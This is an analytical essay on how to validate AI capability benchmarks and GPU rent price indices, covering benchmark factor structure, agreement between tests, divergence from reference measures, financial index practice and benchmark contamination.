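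These results are compatible because a dimension can be too small to count as a factor and still improve predictions. Suppose four benchmarks share a small extra ability that accounts for 12% of the variance in each. Together that is about half of one benchmark's variance, far below the 1.57 benchmarks' worth that parallel analysis requires with 96 models. But the other three benchmarks still provide information about the extra ability, so using them slightly improves predictions of the fourth.

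The predictive result is weaker evidence for an economic ability than it appears. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks more, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time and left the other three in the data. Hiding all four at once would have shown whether academic tests alone contain that information.

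The improvement also depends on the prediction method. The three factors improved predictions with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, but increased the squared error by 0.18 to 0.23 with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. The linear result deserves more trust because tree methods need more data than 96 cases provide and predicted worse than the linear ones throughout. However, Zhu's plan had not specified a method in advance.

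A plain average is also a weak baseline. A regression on three factors can give more weight to the less noisy benchmarks, which could improve predictions even if only one ability existed. A well-estimated single factor would have been a fairer comparison. Zhu did try the first factor alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, which is surprisingly low for a "dominant" factor. This is probably because the factor's exact composition is hard to estimate when the benchmarks are so similar, a problem Zhu mentions in connection with reproducing the results.

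### Do tests of the same concept agree?

Factor analysis ignores the names of the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead followed the spirit of Campbell and Fiske and grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 rank the models.

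Tests of the same capability usually agreed, but tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed just as well. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether giving each model two ability scores predicted its answers better than giving it one. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two scores raised that chance by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests and by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge test. Summarization was the only capability the tests distinguished from the others.

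By contrast, safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same concept. A model's result on one bias benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another. The tests may still be sound, since "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies.

One pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal, did separate clearly. Over-refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmless requests, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Scoring the two separately improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. An overall safety score that averaged them would hide the trade-off.

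Test results often agreed more when the tests shared a format than when they shared a subject. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by an AI judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Similarly, results for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than results for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske had found the same pattern in schoolchildren's ratings of one another.

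BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how a test can measure something other than its subject. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced one that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Burnell and colleagues had earlier found that BBQ loads almost entirely on their reasoning factor. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A company could therefore improve its reported result by releasing a more capable model, even if that model were no less biased.

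Desai and colleagues note as a limitation that they did not remove general ability before comparing concepts. A strong general factor could hide a real but smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge. Their results therefore support a single score as a rough summary of the capability tests they used, but do not show that the abilities are identical or support a single score for safety.

### What happens when people take the tests

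All these studies compare AI models only with one another. Most of the models have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so two abilities could be correlated across them without being the same ability. Adding people to the comparison shows that such abilities can be separate.

Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The ECI's formula can't fit both patterns, because it predicts that a person who is above a model on the scale will score higher on both puzzles and science. A one-dimensional version of the ECI with human baselines worked only after its builders left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

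The same builders then developed a four-axis Bayesian version, finished around the end of August 2026. It gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four loadings, a₁ to a₄, along with a difficulty d and a guessing rate g:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The builders named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and similar puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). On the science axis, the best models scored above every group of people, including committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the subject 81.2%, and skilled generalists 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the fluid axis, the best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts.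 GPT-6 Astra's much-improved results on ARC-AGI-3 came later, so the gap with experts may have narrowed or closed.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis. Some of that advantage must come from the human results, which a single axis cannot fit. The number four is also far from settled. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the builders added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups at different levels, mainly on the agentic axis.

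The legacy axis may group tests from the same period rather than measure an ability. The eight tests that define it best have no results for models newer than mid-2024. If so, release date has affected the analysis again, this time by producing what looks like a skill.

### One number as a summary

A single score can be useful even if it doesn't reflect a single ability, just as a consumer price index is useful although no single force sets the prices of both bread and haircuts. Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical summary of correlations and as a real capacity that causes them. The summary can exist without the capacity. If every test draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of those skills, all the tests will correlate and a general factor will appear.

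A single number summarizes benchmark results well. Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor justifies an overall score, and in their data that factor accounted for about 94% of the variance in such a score. In Zhu's data, release timing and model size explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. The average therefore carries a good deal of information beyond how new or large a model is.

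A single score works best for comparing models of very different overall ability, such as those released two years apart. It is much less useful for choosing between this month's leaders, which have nearly equal overall scores and differ mostly in which tasks they do well. Maimon and colleagues, for example, show two models with almost the same Chatbot Arena rating, 1322 and 1316, but clearly different strengths. A buyer choosing between such models would learn more from their scores on separate benchmarks.

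### Evidence that would settle the question

Leaderboards are a poor source of evidence here because nobody controls which models are run on which tests. A better study would measure each of several abilities in several formats and run every model on every test, using only models released within a few months of each other. Effects of release date and test format could then no longer be mistaken for differences in ability. The study would need many independent models, and different settings of the same model would not count as independent. Even with 75 models, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.87, which is barely narrow enough to tell whether two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than a reasoning test does with a knowledge test.

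The researchers should also state beforehand which tests belong together, then check that grouping on new models. Zhu treats the economic factor as a hypothesis to be tested in this way. If the same groups kept appearing in new samples, it would be hard to dismiss them as products of a stopping rule. The groups should also help predict results outside the benchmarks, such as whether clients accept a model's work, without using any tests that resemble that work.

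Training experiments would be more decisive than correlations alone, which can't distinguish one cause from several that move together. A developer could give each of several copies of a model extra training in a different skill, then test every copy on all the skills. If training in coding raised scores in science and law about as much as training in those subjects did, a single underlying ability would be the natural explanation. If the gains mostly stayed within the trained skill, the general factor in today's leaderboards would largely reflect developers' habit of improving everything at once.

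## What low divergence from a reference shows

Publishers usually defend an AI index by showing that it stays close to a reference, as when Epoch AI's researchers compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons. This defense is reasonable if the reference is accurate, comes from separate data and is hard to match by luck. Suppose a publisher estimates the average rent of an H100 every month for a year, and an auditor then checks the estimates against invoices from 200 customers the publisher has never dealt with. If rents rose by a third and fell back during the year, and every estimate was within 2% of the invoices, the best explanation is that the index measures rents accurately.

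The strength of this evidence depends on how often a bad index would have matched as well. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if valid) / P(match if invalid)

The likelihood ratio is the share of valid indices that match the reference divided by the share of invalid ones that do. Suppose 100 of 200 indices are valid for some use. In an easy test, 95 of the valid indices match the reference, but so do 80 of the invalid ones, so an index that matches has a 95/175, or 54%, chance of being valid. In a hard test, 95 valid indices still match but only 10 invalid ones do, and the chance rises to 95/105, or 90%.

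| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among valid indices | 95% | 95% |
| Matches among invalid indices | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Chance of validity after a match | 54% | 90% |
| Chance of validity after a failure to match | 20% | 5% |

Passing the easy test barely raises the odds that an index is valid, though failing it counts fairly strongly against the index. About 13 matches in independent easy tests would provide as much evidence as one match in the hard test, but tests of a single index are rarely independent. Nobody has measured how often invalid AI indices match their references, so the 80% and 10% figures rest on judgment about how an invalid index could have passed.

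### How a bad index can match

An index can match a reference simply because it includes that reference. If an index is the average of four uncorrelated, equally variable tests, it correlates at 0.5 with each test because each makes up a quarter of the index. (With k such tests, the correlation is 1/√k.) Price indices that use the same data feed have a similar problem. If the feed keeps showing last week's rents, the indices will agree because they are wrong on the same days.

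A publisher can also adjust an index until it matches the reference. Suppose a worthless index has a 10% chance of matching, as in the hard test, and its publisher tries 20 sets of weights. If the attempts were independent, at least one would match 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A match would then be weak evidence that the index is valid, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell that other weights were tried.

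Any two series that rise over time will correlate, as capability scores do with release dates. If a reference has the values 10, 13, 14, 18 and 20 in five successive years, an index that only counts the years from 1 to 5 correlates with it at 0.99.

Even a constant can stay close to a reference that barely changes. SemiAnalysis's hourly composite for the H100 moved little between July 2025 and March 2026, and a constant $2.80 would have missed the four values given earlier by less than two cents on average. A constant can also do well when models' scores are close together. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 models as AI judges. On the MT-Bench benchmark, all their scores fell within 13.5 points of each other, so guessing the midpoint for every judge would never miss by more than 7 points. On JudgeBench, their scores were spread over 60.4 points, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked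 fifth on MT-Bench, ranked nineteenth.

Errors can also cancel in an average. If H100s rent for $2.00 an hour in America and $3.00 in Europe, an index that lists $2.40 for America and $2.60 for Europe has the right average, but a European customer who relied on it would budget 40 cents an hour too little for each GPU.

Even when the match is real, the reference can be wrong. Suppose an index puts an hour on an H100 at $3.02, and the reference, a median of posted prices, is $3.00. The divergence is two cents, or 0.7%. But customers negotiate discounts and pay $2.40, so the index is 62 cents too high, or 26%. On a futures contract for 730 GPU-hours, the error comes to $452.60. A rival index at $2.45 would be only five cents above the price customers pay, but it would look much worse in the test, with a divergence of 55 cents.

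If an index differs from its reference by d and the reference differs from the target quantity by e, the index's error is between |e − d| and e + d, which here is between 58 and 62 cents. A small d therefore shows only that the index has about the same error as the reference.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Two indices with the same mean squared error can have quite different faults. The mean squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. The variance of a difference between two series is s_I² + s_R² − 2r·s_I·s_R, where s_I and s_R are the standard deviations of the index and the reference and r is their correlation. Rearranging gives:

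Mean squared error = (Ī − R̄)² + (s_I − s_R)² + 2·s_I·s_R·(1 − r)

The first term comes from a difference in means. It is large when an index is always too high or too low, for instance because it uses posted prices when customers get discounts. If the gap is stable, subtracting it removes this error. The second term comes from a difference in spread. An index that carries old prices forward when data are missing will typically move too little, and rescaling it can help. The third term comes from imperfect correlation, which shifting or rescaling the index can't fix. The index may be noisy, late, or measuring something else.

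The table compares three indices over the five days of rents used earlier to illustrate the measures of divergence ($2.00, $2.50, $2.20, $3.00 and $2.80). One is the index that was always 20% too high, another is stuck at $2.50, and the third publishes the previous day's price. The rent on the day before the period is assumed to be $2.80.

| Index | From means | From spread | From correlation | Mean squared error |
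|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% too high | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Always $2.50 | 0 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.136 |
| One day late | 0 | 0 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The constant has the smallest error but is useless. The index that is 20% too high has nearly twice the error, but dividing it by 1.2 removes the error entirely. The late index has exactly the right mean and spread, so it would look flawless in a report that listed only those two statistics.

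Similar patterns appear in real tests. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write cheap benchmarks that reproduce the results of expensive ones. Each agent had 16 hours and could see how seven models had scored on the expensive benchmark. The team then collected new answers from those seven models and from three others that the agents had not seen. These are the results for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, with scores from 0 to 1. A spread ratio below 1 means that the models' scores are closer together on the cheap benchmark than on the expensive one.

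| Agent that built the benchmark | Mean absolute error | Mean difference | Spread ratio | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.030 | +0.018 | 0.428 | 0.137 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.079 | +0.079 | 0.202 | 0.288 | 62% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.082 | −0.060 | 0.985 | 0.190 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.187 | −0.173 | 3.906 | −0.193 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.222 | +0.222 | 0.265 | 0.588 | 60% |

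The benchmark with the smallest error ordered fewer than half of the model pairs correctly, while the one with the largest error had the best rank correlation. That benchmark's mean difference equals its mean absolute error, so its scores were too high for every model, and subtracting a constant would remove much of the error. With only ten models, though, none of these rankings is reliable. A correlation of 0.588 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.89.

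The study also shows that a benchmark tuned on visible models can do worse on fresh answers or unseen models. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its scoring rules and raised its accuracy on pairs of visible models from 65% to 75%, but its final benchmark ordered only 55% of pairs correctly when given fresh answers from the same models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's benchmark ordered 14 of 20 visible pairs correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included an unseen model. Those 22 pairs involve three unseen models, so misplacing two or three of them could account for nearly all the mistakes. An index maker who adds a few new models could easily make the same mistakes.

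### The ECI and Arena ratings

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used the ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. In 12,668 papers, the median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Because this result depends on the ECI, they compared the ECI with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across the 53 models on both scales, the correlation was 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962), and the rank correlation was 0.918.

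This is a better test than comparing the ECI with its own components. Votes on answers and marks on exams are very different methods, and Campbell and Fiske wanted to see agreement between different methods. Gringras and Salahshoor had also said in advance that they would discuss whether the two scales were diverging if the correlation fell below 0.80.

That would have been a low bar for a test of validity. If both scales correlated at 0.9 with release date, a figure chosen for illustration, the trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them. The actual 0.934 would then imply a correlation of about 0.65 among models of the same age:

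(0.934 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.65

On that assumption, the match is still evidence of something beyond the passage of time, but weaker evidence than 0.934 makes it look.

Even with a correlation of 0.934, the ECI and Arena ratings can also differ on individual models. The part of the ECI that Arena ratings do not predict has a standard deviation 36% as large as the ECI's, since √(1 − 0.934²) = 0.36. If the 53 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 3.6 points, whereas the four leading models of the summer were within 1.4 points of one another.

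Nor is Arena the target quantity. Suppose that Arena ratings correlate at 0.7 with how useful models are at some job. Combining correlations of a and b gives only a range for the third:

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If the ECI's correlation with Arena is 0.934 and Arena's correlation with usefulness is 0.7, the correlation between the ECI and usefulness could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.91. A law firm can't determine where its own work falls in this range from the ECI's match with Arena.

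The match is good enough for the main finding of *Frontier Lag*. On the Arena scale, the median paper was 94 points behind the best available model, whose answer voters would prefer about 63% of the time. The gap was also positive on the Artificial Analysis scale. A finer comparison held up less well. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each tested model was behind a stronger model that the same developer had released at about the same time. They counted a model as stronger only if its ECI was higher, so this gap had to be positive on the ECI. The median gap was 112 points on Arena, but it was zero on the Artificial Analysis scale because of ties that they could not explain.

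They also planned to recalculate the ECI with other weights, for example by counting only the coding and mathematics benchmarks, but did not report the results. Those results could have shown whether the findings depend on the mix of benchmarks.

### Testing benchmarks against other benchmarks

Researchers often compare a new benchmark with established ones, a practice called benchmark agreement testing. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. They mostly measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They found that the measured agreement could vary greatly depending on three choices researchers make.

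Agreement between benchmarks depended on three choices. The first was the reference benchmark. Chatbot Arena had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.87 with MT-Bench but only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, though any of the three would have seemed a reasonable reference for the others. The second was the number of models compared. The tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, and results based on a few models varied widely by chance. The third was how similar the models were. Benchmarks agreed less about models that were close in rank, and they almost never agreed on the top three. A high correlation across all models is therefore little help to a buyer choosing among the best ones.

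Perlitz's team also objected to fixed cut-offs such as 0.7 or 0.8, partly because the ordinary correlation of scores runs about 0.2 higher than tau for the same pair of benchmarks. They recommended using at least ten randomly chosen models and comparing each benchmark with an average of many others. A benchmark passes if its agreement with that average is no more than one standard deviation below what is typical for other benchmarks. These steps made the results more reliable, cutting the variation between repeated tests by about two-thirds, from 0.31 to 0.10. But if all the benchmarks share a flaw, so does their average. If agreement scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 84% of benchmarks would pass however good or bad they were as a group.

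Later work has not settled on these rules. *Benchmark^2* (2026) scores a benchmark's quality partly by its average tau with others in the same field, and calls values above 0.7 high and below 0.4 low. A sound test of a skill that older tests missed would get a low mark. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares a multilingual evaluation with four references and gets taus of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. Five models form only ten pairs, so these values mean that eight, seven, six and five pairs were in the same order. A random ranking would reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, and the paper rightly treats the numbers as descriptive.

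In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluate one another, and their rankings correlate at 0.71 to 0.93 with those of well-known mathematics and programming benchmarks. The paper presents the agreement as support for the method's reliability and the remaining disagreement as a sign that the method offers a complementary perspective. Without a threshold for sufficient agreement, it is hard to say how much disagreement would have counted against the method.

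General ability can also make two tests agree when they are meant to measure different things. Scores on *EQ-Bench* (2023), a test of emotional intelligence, correlated strongly with scores on the academic test MMLU and less strongly with those on another test of emotional intelligence. A measure of a separate trait should show the opposite pattern, though this result suits one aim of EQ-Bench, which was to predict how intelligent a model seems to its users. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about measures of persuasiveness. It cites a large study in which bigger models lost most of their advantage in persuading people once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic. Two persuasion tests could therefore agree because both reward models that follow instructions.

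### Short benchmarks that match long ones

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so researchers look for small sets of questions that predict the full score. The full score is the right reference here because it is what the short version is meant to estimate. If the full benchmark measures mathematics poorly, a short version that predicts its score perfectly will measure mathematics just as poorly. The predictions are often accurate. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, concluded that 100 selected questions are enough to estimate a score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, predicted scores on a public leaderboard to within 3.2% on average from 0.25% of its questions.

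*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method used full results from some models to predict the scores of others, from which it had only 50 answers each. In one version of the test, the researchers chose the models to be predicted at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the best 30%, which is closer to a developer releasing a new leading model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

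| Method | Randomly chosen models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression did well in the random version because it had learned how models of that kind behave. It did badly when the new models were better than any in its training data. Asking 200 questions instead of 50 hardly helped, and the error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average. More answers reduce random error, but the regression's error came from a wrong assumption about new models. AIPW still did well because it compares its predictions with the new model's 50 actual answers and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

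The ECI's builders tested it by hiding a random tenth of the scores at a time, which resembles the easier version of Zhang and colleagues' test. The ECI's formula belongs to the same family as P-IRT, which lost much less accuracy than regression did, so we have some reason for optimism. A direct test would fit the index only to models released before a certain date, then use a few scores from each later model to predict the rest.

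*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares new prediction methods by mean absolute error. But a benchmark can have a low error and still rank models badly, as the cheap versions of SWE-bench showed.

### How financial index providers test their prices

Providers of financial indices have tested their products for longer, and exchanges already use some of them to settle futures. Bitcoin is a useful comparison for GPU rents because it also trades in many places at slightly different prices.

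CCData published a report (2025) meant to show that its cryptocurrency price indices are representative and replicable. Its main index averages trade prices from many exchanges, weighted by volume. For 96% of 1,128 pairs (a coin priced in a particular currency), the index was on average within 0.5% of the median price over three months. But the median came from the same exchanges as the index, so the comparison mainly tests the weighting and the filters for odd trades. It would not reveal a price that was wrong on all the exchanges. Some gaps on single days were much larger than the average, mostly for thinly traded coins. The test also covered under a fifth of the more than 6,000 pairs in the index, because it left out those with few exchanges or no recent trades.

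The report's "backtesting" section describes a different test, in which CCData recalculated the index from the original trades with separate software. For all 200 pairs tested, the result was within 0.1% of the published value on average. This shows that the calculation is reliable and that an outsider with the same data could repeat it, but it is no evidence that the exchanges' prices are representative.

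A more informative result in the same report is that when CCData revised its list of exchanges in June, prices for the affected pairs changed by 1.19% on average, but by only 0.01% for the 20 most traded. The choice of exchanges thus matters a good deal for minor coins but hardly at all for major ones. Publishers of GPU indices could run the same test by leaving out one provider at a time.

CF Benchmarks' *Suitability Analysis of the CME CF BRR* (2023) describes a test closer to how people use an index. The BRR is the daily bitcoin price that settles CME's bitcoin futures, and it is based on trades between 3 and 4 p.m. in London. CF Benchmarks simulated an investor buying or selling 85 bitcoins, then worth about $2.5 million, in small trades during that hour. The investor's price was usually within one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of the published price, or $250 on the whole order.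 On the worst day in 15 months, the gap was 12 basis points, or $3,000.

The simulation still uses the index's own exchanges and assumes that the investor's orders do not move the price. But it tests whether users could have traded at the published number, which matters to them. For GPUs, a tester could try to rent machines at the index price every day and record how often a provider accepts. Attempts to rent the H100s that were sold out in February and March 2026 would have counted as failures, even if the index had matched every posted price.

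CF Benchmarks also compared prices between exchanges minute by minute. The correlation between one exchange's prices and another's fell below 0.5 on less than 1% of days, but this pattern did not hold around the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November 2022, when investors most needed to know what a bitcoin was worth.

### When high divergence is not a failure

An index can differ from its reference because the reference is worse, as when the mercury thermometer differed from touch. The $2.45 index in the earlier example failed its test for this reason. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks have been properly checked for validity, so a new one usually has to be compared with others that may be invalid. They also note that two reasoning benchmarks can disagree because they define reasoning differently, and both definitions may be sensible. They therefore compared each benchmark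 with a group of others rather than just one, which helps if most of the group is valid.

Noise in the reference also limits how well even a perfect index can match it. The highest expected correlation between the two is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the index has a reliability of 0.9 and the reference 0.6, the limit is √0.54, or about 0.73. An index that reached 0.70 would have done almost as well as possible, but it would fail a fixed cut-off of 0.8.

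Timing can also cause divergence. If posted prices lag behind contract prices, as SemiAnalysis argues, an index of new contracts will diverge from posted prices because its data are more recent. If posted prices later moved toward the index, that would be evidence for the index.

Sometimes an index is meant to diverge from existing ones. Perlitz and colleagues note that the makers of a benchmark for a new trait use its low agreement with existing benchmarks to show that it adds something. Low agreement alone can't establish this, because random scores would also have low agreement with every benchmark. The makers would also need to show that the new benchmark gives stable results and predicts something that existing benchmarks don't.

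The publisher of a bad index can offer all these explanations too. How plausible they are depends on how likely a valid index was to match. In the easy test at the start, a valid index fails only 5% of the time and an invalid one 20%, so a failure multiplies the odds that the index is invalid by four. If the reference were so noisy that valid indices failed 50% of the time and invalid ones 60%, a failure would barely change those odds. A publisher who thinks the reference is that noisy should say so before the test, and should then not cite a match as evidence that the index is valid.

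### Tests that separate good indices from bad ones

A bad index would probably fail a good test. The simplest way to check this is to build some deliberately bad indices and run them through the same test. The bad index could be a model's release date for a capability scale, or last month's price for a rent index. If it matches the reference almost as well as the real index does, the real index's match is only weak evidence that it measures what it claims to.

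The reference should be data that the index makers have never used, and it should differ from their data in ways that matter to users. For capability scales, that means using later and stronger models, because regression did better than simple averaging on random hold-outs but was three times worse on the models of most interest. For rent indices, it could mean using invoices from customers outside the publisher's network.

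Comparing changes instead of levels removes much of the agreement that comes from a shared trend. For example, SemiAnalysis's hourly and one-year prices agreed almost perfectly in levels while rents were falling, but their monthly changes did not agree in the period that included the shortage. Part of that contrast comes from the different period and part from the different measure. Changes are also noisier. If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), which would exceed most of the gains between one model and the next. It is therefore better to compare capability scales on gains over a year or more, or on models of the same age.

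Checking subgroups reveals errors that cancel out in an average. Gringras and Salahshoor list three groups that the ECI might rank wrongly: models built mainly for coding, models adapted to a field such as medicine, and older models that Epoch AI did not retest after it began taking reasoning settings into account. They did not test any of these. For rents, the obvious groupings are by contract length, region and type of provider. A publisher that checks 20 groups should expect about one to miss a 5% threshold by chance, so it should recheck a single miss with new data.

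Divergence in stressed periods is worth reporting separately, because in calm periods a constant does nearly as well as a good index. The GPU shortage of early 2026 was a stressed period for compute indices, as the arrival of reasoning models was for capability scales. Such periods are rare, and each counts as one event no matter how many days of data it contains, so an index that stayed close to its reference through one shortage may still diverge when prices collapse.

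Finally, the publisher should fix the reference, the period, the measure of divergence and the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several references and report the one that diverges least from the index. The pass mark should depend on the use. For a firm that settles contracts on an index, it could be a mean difference of no more than five cents from prices paid in every region, both on average and in the worst month. A forecaster could ignore the index's level and require it to predict the direction of the next year's changes better than a straight-line trend does.

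## Whether an index stays accurate when people gain from moving it

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the index, which is reasonable for a new index that few people use. But a developer at the top of a leaderboard wins customers, and once futures trade on a rent index, a one-cent change in the index is worth money to someone. An index that was accurate when its publisher validated it can therefore become less accurate because people came to rely on it.

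In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A later version of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks. The law doesn't give a rate for this, so one has to look at how people could move a particular index.

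People can move an index in three main ways. They can change the inputs, for example by training a model on the test questions. They can change their behavior only where it is measured, as when a company submits a specially tuned model that its customers can't get. Or they can report selectively, by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. Selective reporting is hard to catch by checking the data, because every published number can be genuine.

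### Leaked test questions

A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects that AI developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

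Memorized solutions help a model most on faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that require a function name that the task description doesn't give. A model trained on the original fix can supply that name. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the fixes could hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

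Reciting an answer proves exposure, but not how many points the exposure was worth. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates this for four public base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out another complete question with its answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and even preserved a typo. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong:

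| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first to last, but it assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. Its score without leaks is probably between 68.55 and 85.17. All three rivals score within that range, so the study proves that ERNIE was exposed to leaked problems but doesn't settle the ranking. About three-quarters of ERNIE's loss comes from three benchmarks (HumanEval, GSM8K and the science test OpenBookQA). Contamination of a few tests can therefore change the order in an average of 20.

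### Old questions against new ones

Another way to measure contamination is to compare scores on published questions with scores on new versions of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats one such test, MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known coding tasks. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

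These drops are hard to interpret because the changed tasks may be harder. The same problem affects *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, on which 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 secret ones. Contamination would raise scores on the public questions, but the two sets may differ in difficulty, so the paper rightly declines to treat the gap as a test of contamination.

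Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, accounted for question difficulty more carefully. They compared 47 public models' scores on 3,691 questions with their scores on paraphrases of those questions. On the HellaSwag benchmark, paraphrasing lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points, so they measured each model's drop relative to a clean model's. The rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 with newly written questions.

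The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also had results for models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one fell 17 places on GSM8K when scored on paraphrases. They conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts and so rarely changes their order. In their simulation, the ranking changed little until half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions.

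That is good evidence about those 47 models, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and they range from small to very large, so their order is hard to change. ERNIE's results suggest that contamination can now differ much more between rivals. Even if rivals were equally contaminated, an index that ranked every generation of models correctly could overstate the rate of progress if each generation had seen more of the tests than the last.

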